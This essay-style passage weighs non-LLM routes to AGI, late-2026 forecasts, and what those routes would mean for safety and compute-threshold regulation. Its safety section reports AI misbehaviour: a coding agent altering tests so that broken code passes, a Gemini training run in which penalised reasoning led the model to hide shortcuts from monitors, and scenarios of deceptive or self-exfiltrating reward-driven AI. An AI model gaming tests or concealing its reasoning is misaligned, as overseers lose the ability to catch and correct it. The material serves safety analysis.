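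The critic estimates the computation needed for the final step, from the best human level to strongly superhuman, by measuring skill in standard deviations, a unit of spread. In a group of a few hundred thousand players, the best might be about 4.5 standard deviations above the middle, and "strongly superhuman" here means 3 above that. In Go, each tenfold increase in computation improved AlphaGo Zero's family of programs by 2 to 4 standard deviations, so the last 3 took about 6 to 30 times as much computation. For general work at the level of top humans, the critic expects a gain of only 1.2 per tenfold increase, so the last 3 would take about 300 times as much.

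How long that takes depends on how much computation the first human-level system uses. If it runs on one graphics card, 300 cards are easy to buy, and Byrnes's sudden jump is plausible even on the critic's figures. If it needs all of the largest data centre in the world, a 300-fold increase takes about four years at the fourfold yearly growth that Shah and colleagues describe, or about two and a half if algorithms also keep improving. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much computation intelligence needs, which nobody has measured.

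Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were good but not superhuman. The critic pointed out that, if the comparison holds, LLMs would do a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrived. By late 2026 that prediction looks increasingly accurate, which makes superintelligence less likely to appear in a world like that of 2025.

### What a second route adds

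A toy calculation shows how much another route matters. Let p be the chance that LLMs reach AGI by a certain date and q the chance that another approach does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who gives LLMs a 50% chance and the other route 10% gets a total of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. Someone who gives each of them 10% gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The other route adds 5 percentage points to the first total and 9 to the second, because it changes the outcome only if LLMs fail.

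The difference is much larger in years. Suppose these chances cover the next four years and the yearly chance stays constant. The believer in LLMs would then put even odds on AGI arriving within four years without the other route, and within about three and a half with it. For the sceptic, the other route would cut the time to even odds from about 26 years to 13. Neolabs therefore give little reason for shorter timelines to anyone who already expects LLMs to succeed soon.

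Real routes are not independent, though, and the table shows how some simple changes affect both people.

| Assumption | LLMs 50%, other 10% | LLMs 10%, other 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 55% | 19% |
| Both fail unless a shared condition, with a 60% chance, holds | 52% | 18% |
| A shift of resources doubles the other route's chance and costs LLMs a tenth of theirs | 56% | 27% |
| The same shift costs LLMs a fifth of their chance | 52% | 26% |
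| LLMs that do research triple the other route's chance | 65% | 37% |

The second row describes a weakness that several routes share. For example, deep learning of any kind might prove too inefficient for AGI, in which case LLMs, world models and learning from experience would all fail. The effect is small here because one of the two chances is already small, but it grows when somebody adds up six supposedly separate routes.

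The routes can also be linked in the opposite way. If Alexander is right, the large labs will put serious effort into alternatives only once LLMs stall. Suppose the other route has a 2% chance if LLMs succeed and 18% if they don't. Its overall chance is still 10%, but it now succeeds mostly in cases where LLMs fail, so the believer's total rises to 59%.

Other AI research competes with LLMs for resources, since a chip that trains a world model isn't training an LLM. People who believe LLMs will lead to general intelligence expect that moving chips to other research would bring it almost no sooner, and would delay it if LLM progress slowed much, whereas sceptics expect the move to help either way. This helps explain why people who disagree about LLMs also disagree about where the money should go. Few resources are being diverted from LLMs at present, and most neolab money comes from investors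 rather than the large labs' budgets, but a chip shortage would make the competition more direct.

### LLMs that search for their successors

The last row of the table has the largest effect, and some evidence already supports it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, collects figures from the autumn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

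Patel thinks AI research suits LLMs even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which it can measure. One of his examples is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier, because many had already noticed that attention made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across long texts. An agent that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it.

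LLMs could discover their replacement that way. But the figures from Anthropic describe well-scoped tasks at a company that builds LLMs, and there are reasons to think automated researchers will mostly improve the kind of model they already are. In pretraining, an LLM's error on unseen text is a good measure of its progress. JEPA researchers have no equally convenient measure, because a collapsed network can have zero prediction error and better predictions do not reliably lead to better plans. An automated researcher that follows the clearest measure of progress will therefore tend to work on LLMs.

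In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measures that would work for any paradigm, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These would help an agent recognise a better system once one existed, but a method still in small experiments would score close to zero on all of them, so an agent guided by the scores would abandon it. Patel also describes a study of public datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The improvements came mostly from filtering text and generating synthetic text. LLM agents can easily take over that work, but it doesn't lead to alternatives to LLMs.

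In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different. If good ideas then matter more than good engineering, small labs could benefit most, because they have ideas but few engineers. A lab like AMI Labs could test in a week what now takes months, although it would still need the chips.

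Byrnes expects LLMs to help the search for the missing learning method only as earlier research tools did, like a software library or a search engine. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now, because LLMs have proved open conjectures, which no software library does. But mathematicians had already stated those conjectures exactly, and nobody can yet state exactly what the new learning method should do.

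### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters use different definitions of AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that a comparison with "humans" could mean the best person at a task, an average one or one picked at random. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years later, could also make exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories.

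| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years | Further advances on several unsolved problems |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | LLMs that automate AI research |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 | LLMs that automate AI research |
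| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | The same, but less likely to take off |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Even odds by 2040 | Slower progress, with more computation and data |

Legg is one of Shah's co-authors, and their definition of the current paradigm is broad enough to include most of the alternatives. Legg's forecast should therefore not count as a prediction that LLMs alone will be enough for general intelligence.

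Demis Hassabis now expects artificial general intelligence within three years, sooner than he previously forecast, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). A critical essay, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, objects that he also lists long-standing, unsolved research problems. It proposes forecasting each missing piece separately, such as continual learning, world models and the ability to generate creative ideas. This is useful, but it can mislead if several pieces depend on the same advance. Five independent pieces that each have an 80% chance of arriving within three years have only a 33% chance of all arriving by then, but the chance would be 80% if one new learning method supplied them all.

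Patel's forecast combines the two routes. He describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. He expects LLMs that are good at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he thinks the resulting system might work quite differently from an LLM.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosts Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would quickly disappear. Erdil puts the chance of such a runaway process over the next three years at 10% to 20%. If chips and data do limit progress, a method that needs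 far less of both would be much more valuable, so the case for alternatives to large language models is stronger if Erdil is right.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. If that happened, a company like AMI Labs, which allowed three to five years to build fairly general systems, would finish too late to affect when superintelligence arrives.

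Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest computer game store, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If LLMs do both, LeCun's and Byrnes's positions will be harder to defend. If the robots succeed with models like Figure's and Generalist's, which use no weights from a language model, the other routes will deserve some of the credit.

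## What a different route would change for safety and regulation

Most methods for controlling AI were developed for LLMs, and several work only because of how LLMs are made. Overseers can read an LLM's reasoning because it reasons in words. Developers can make it helpful with fairly little extra training because it has already learned from human writing what helpful people are like. Lawmakers have tied their rules to the large amount of computation used to train LLMs. Each of these safeguards could fail for an AI built differently, even if it were no more capable than an LLM.

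### Reasoning that people can read

A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token. If it has 100 layers, it can do at most 100 calculation steps in sequence before it writes something down. To go further, it has to write out an intermediate result and continue from it. LLMs therefore do much of their reasoning on hard problems in text, which a person or another program can check.

OpenAI researchers measured how much access to a model's reasoning helps in catching misbehavior in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They had a weaker model look for cheating by a coding agent, such as changing a test so that broken code would pass. The weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions.

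A network that reasons in latent representations doesn't write out its reasoning. The Tiny Recursive Model passes a Sudoku through the equivalent of up to 672 layers (42 in each of 16 rounds) before it gives its final answer. A researcher can print the draft answer after each round, but it doesn't show why the model changed a 4 to a 7. A JEPA planner compares lists that may contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

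Some alternatives to LLMs give people more to inspect. A generative world model can show its predictions as video, and program synthesis produces rules that a programmer can read. LLMs could become less readable if developers let them pass their internal state from one step to the next without putting it into words.

Even written reasoning is a fragile safeguard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written thoughts. Over the run, words associated with such cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would become:

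| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who relied on the model's words would have seen a small improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

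Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. Written reasoning can therefore mislead, but latent reasoning would leave no record in words. The written record is still worth having, since the weaker model in OpenAI's study caught far more cheating with it than without it.

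### Imitation and reward

The motives of a future AI may also depend on how developers build it. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like learning method to replace LLMs, thinks an AI built this way would be far more dangerous than an LLM. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an AI acting at random would almost never found a company or prove a theorem, so something must explain why a competent AI picks actions that work. Byrnes sees two explanations that hold up in practice: the AI copies what skilled people do, or it searches for actions that bring about something it wants.

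LLMs mostly copy. In pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in people. Someone who hears a word learns to predict a sound, but saying the word takes commands to the mouth and throat, and people imitate one another only when they want to. He illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented chances that a model will produce a difficult proof:

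| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on preferences | 1% |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten between the first row and the last. This measure overstates pretraining's importance, because a network with random weights can do nothing. A user would care more that the last stage raised a 1% chance to 30%. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning could become more important in LLMs, and says people should worry more about LLMs if it does.

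Byrnes argues that an AI that copies people picks up some of their decency along with their skills. Kind behaviour in human writing is seldom the first step of a scheme. An AI that learns only from reward does not pick up this decency. In his example, a person with no social feelings sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. That person would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would feel no pull to behave as Ahmed does. Similarly, a reward-driven AI could understand people very well without caring about them.

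He then divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: kindness that lasts, kindness that ends when betrayal becomes advantageous, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes most of the third kind but cannot separate the first two, because they look the same to raters. Training on checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating. The increase in cheating during Google's training run fits this account, though it was a single small run.

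A better reward is hard to write. Programmers can punish an agent only for the lies they notice, so it may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks the human brain solves this with inborn drives towards compassion and fitting in, which might take a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code to describe. Nobody knows what those lines are, and Byrnes is trying to find them.

Continual learning would also make an AI harder to oversee. Suppose an AI spends six months building a company, and a weaker, trusted AI checks one in a thousand of its decisions. The checker can't judge a decision without knowing what the first AI has learned since it started, so it would have to repeat most of the work. The first AI would also have changed since it was tested before release, so those test results might no longer apply.

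Some developers' safety methods rely on what LLMs learn from human writing. According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an LLM has already learned characters such as "helpful" and "harmless", and a few dozen examples can be enough to select them. Its author thinks Anthropic relies mainly on this method and doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. An agent that had never read human writing would have no such characters to select.

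Even so, Byrnes does not recommend building AGI from LLMs. He doubts it is possible. If it were, he expects developers would get there by relying much more on reward and continual learning, which would weaken the qualities that make today's models mild.

### Replies to the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered that many current safety techniques would carry over to a reward-driven system. He named training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) and control (limiting and monitoring an AI that might be hostile). He also expects developers to use LLMs as parts of any such system, so the change would be gradual.

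Other commenters pointed out that spam filters are already hard to fool, that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and that Anthropic reduced cheating between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 after users noticed it. Byrnes replied that engineers achieved these results by watching failures and fixing them. That method won't work if the first serious failure is an AI copying itself out of its developers' reach, because they may not get a second attempt. One reader thought that LLMs with more and more reinforcement learning would at least give researchers a series of partly dangerous systems to practise on before the last step.

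Byrnes restated the argument in 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent new things, since people do, and might keep human social instincts while doing so. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of LLMs in a sealed simulation for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build a civilisation, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they could only judge ideas by success at reaching goals, and that over the centuries this process would replace what they had learned from people.

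The thought experiment is persuasive about thousands of years without human contact, but less so about the next ten, when AI companies will still have people and human data to correct their models. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questions a different step. He argues that it does not logically follow that an AI with strange and inhuman motives would be a disaster.

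Byrnes's argument also fits some alternatives much better than others. It fits Ineffable Intelligence closely because the company plans to use no imitation, and a JEPA planner fairly well because the planner searches for actions that reach a goal. It applies less to Figure and Generalist, which train their robots to imitate human movement, and to Dreamer 4, which copied Minecraft players before it practised. The useful distinction is how much of a system's behaviour comes from copying people and how much from pursuing a reward, and the share from reward is growing in LLMs too.

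### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun thinks his approach would be safer than LLMs. An LLM learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples, and users keep finding wordings that the examples did not cover. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that can either react directly to what it perceives or plan its actions. His safety argument rests on the planning, and in later talks he calls such a design "objective-driven AI". When the system plans, it predicts the result of each possible plan and picks the one with the lowest cost:

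total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The task cost measures how far the result is from the goal. The guardrail costs are fixed penalties that engineers write and the user cannot change. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup while a child stands near the table. The task cost is the number of seconds the robot takes, and a guardrail adds 100 if the robot comes within a metre of the child.

| Plan | Time | Predicted distance from the child | Guardrail cost | Total cost |
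|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the room | 5 seconds | 0.2 metres | 100 | 105 |
| Around the table | 9 seconds | 1.5 metres | 0 | 9 |

A robot with an explicit rule to go around tables does so however its owner phrases the request. Engineers can also read the rule and test it, which they can't do with a learned behavior spread across billions of weights.

The main objection is that somebody has to express safety as an objective that stays correct when a planner searches hard for the plans that score best on it. A rule to stay a metre from the child is easy to write down, but "don't harm anyone" is not. Byrnes has argued since before his 2025 essay that LeCun's design leaves this problem unsolved. In his example, a planner told that it is good for people to be happy might drug them by force. Similarly, a robot could satisfy the one-metre guardrail by shutting the child in another room.

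A guardrail also depends on accurate predictions. Some JEPA encoders have left out objects that mattered to their task. If an encoder left the child out of its summary of the scene, both plans would have a guardrail cost of zero and the robot would go straight across.

LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails step by step, as they did with jet engines. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore largely about whether the early failures will be visible and small enough to learn from. They probably will be for household robots, but that is much less certain for a system that can deceive the people who test it.

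### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to avoid giving AI goals at all. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper he co-wrote that year, describes a system with no reward to pursue in the world. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system treats human writing as evidence to explain, so from the sentence "the earth is flat" it takes only the fact that somebody wrote those words.

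One proposed use is to check the actions of other AI systems. The probability that an action a causes harm, given data D, is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(theory | D) × P(harm | a, theory)

which adds up the danger under every theory, weighted by how likely each theory is. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 10% probability puts it at 30%. The total is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A system that blocked anything above 1% would stop the action. If it had trusted only the most likely theory, it would have allowed it.

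The obvious difficulty is that people want agents. A customer who can ask the predictor which action is most likely to win a contract can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that carries out the answer and asks again. Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act for themselves are worth more to their owners and can learn more by choosing what to try. Bengio partly answers this objection by accepting that other companies will build agents and planning to use the predictor as a guard. But the guard would have to predict the behaviour of systems as capable as itself, and nobody has shown how to weigh all the plausible theories of something as complicated as the real world.

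### Which models the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Act defines these models by their generality and their ability to do a wide range of tasks. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models have further duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents.

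California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

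To place a model on these scales, a useful rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion weights for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Tiny Recursive Model trained for 36 hours on a GPU. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous estimate of the GPU's speed, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The other four models in the table are hypothetical.

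| Model | Training operations | General-purpose in the EU? | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Frontier model in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model for Sudoku | 10²⁰ | No | No | No |
| Text model with 1 billion weights, each used ten times per token; 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | Probably not | No | No |
| Robot world model with 10 billion weights that predicts latent representations; 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | Probably not | No | No |
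| World model of the same size that generates video from text | 6 × 10²³ | Probably | No | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Agent trained only in simulated worlds | 2 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Regulators lose nothing by leaving out the small recursive model, because a Sudoku program poses no risk that these laws address. The two world models are a harder case because they could control the same robot equally well, yet the EU's test would probably cover only the one that makes video. The agent in the last row produces its own experience, so lawyers could argue over whether it learned from a "broad data set". If it outputs only actions, it would also fail the second part of the EU's indicative test.

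European officials can partly correct this. The guidelines allow exceptions when a model is general but fails the test, and the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Robots must also meet ordinary product safety rules, and the AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk uses, whatever the model inside. But those rules cover a particular product or use, not the general abilities of a model still in development.

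A brain-like system of the kind Byrnes expects would fall almost entirely outside these compute-based rules. He estimates that it would need a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. If that was about 10²⁴ operations, the brain-like system would need 10²¹, which is 100 times below the lowest European threshold and 100,000 times below California's.

Continual learning would also make the thresholds harder to apply. Both laws count the total computation used for training, which makes sense when training ends before release. If an assistant keeps learning in thousands of offices, each copy becomes a different model, and it isn't obvious who should count the operations or when each copy should be tested again.

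California imposes its heaviest duties on AI developers, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only when their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A neolab could raise a billion dollars and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, yet avoid those duties because it has no revenue.

Some LLMs already fall below the California threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the company's training computation had usually been too high, so regulators can't easily check the figure themselves. The law still covers Anthropic, because some duties apply once a company has trained any frontier model, but the duties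 tied to each new frontier model would not apply to most of its releases.

Better algorithms are making compute thresholds less effective even without a new paradigm. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a threshold remains an easy way to identify companies worth watching, but it is a poor way to decide which of their models are dangerous. SB 53 allows for this problem by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

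### Who works on safety for other designs

Safety researchers concentrate on LLMs, though there appears to be no published count of researchers by the kind of AI they study. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes the field's more or less standard approach as "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that AGI will come from roughly the methods already in use. That assumption doesn't strictly exclude world models or reinforcement learning, but the systems available for experiments are mostly LLMs.

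Byrnes is an exception. He told Shapira in a February 2026 interview, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that he works on LLMs much less than most people in AI safety and that reinforcement learning has become "a forgotten backwater". He meant the branch that trains agents by reward alone, since LLM companies use reinforcement learning heavily. A year of remarkable results from LLMs did not change his plans. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) wrote in December that he is still working on the same main threat as in 2019.

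*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* argued in 2025 that the safety community had "seriously overindexed" on LLMs. It proposed moving some resources to models that keep learning, and suggested that people might raise such a model through interaction, as they raise children, instead of training it once and releasing it. Its forecast of a rapid breakthrough was wrong, which weakens the case for urgency but not the case for doing some research on the question.

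There are good reasons to concentrate on LLMs. Hundreds of millions of people use them now, and a researcher can test an idea on a real model the same afternoon. Someone who studies the motives of a brain-like AGI has only theory, neuroscience and small simulated agents to work with. Familiarity with LLMs has also made some researchers more hopeful. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes becoming less pessimistic over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them, and guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. If another kind of AI replaced LLMs, part of that progress would no longer apply.

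Safer alternatives to large language models receive much less money than alternatives in general. LawZero started with about $30 million in donations, roughly 3% of what AMI Labs raised in its first round.
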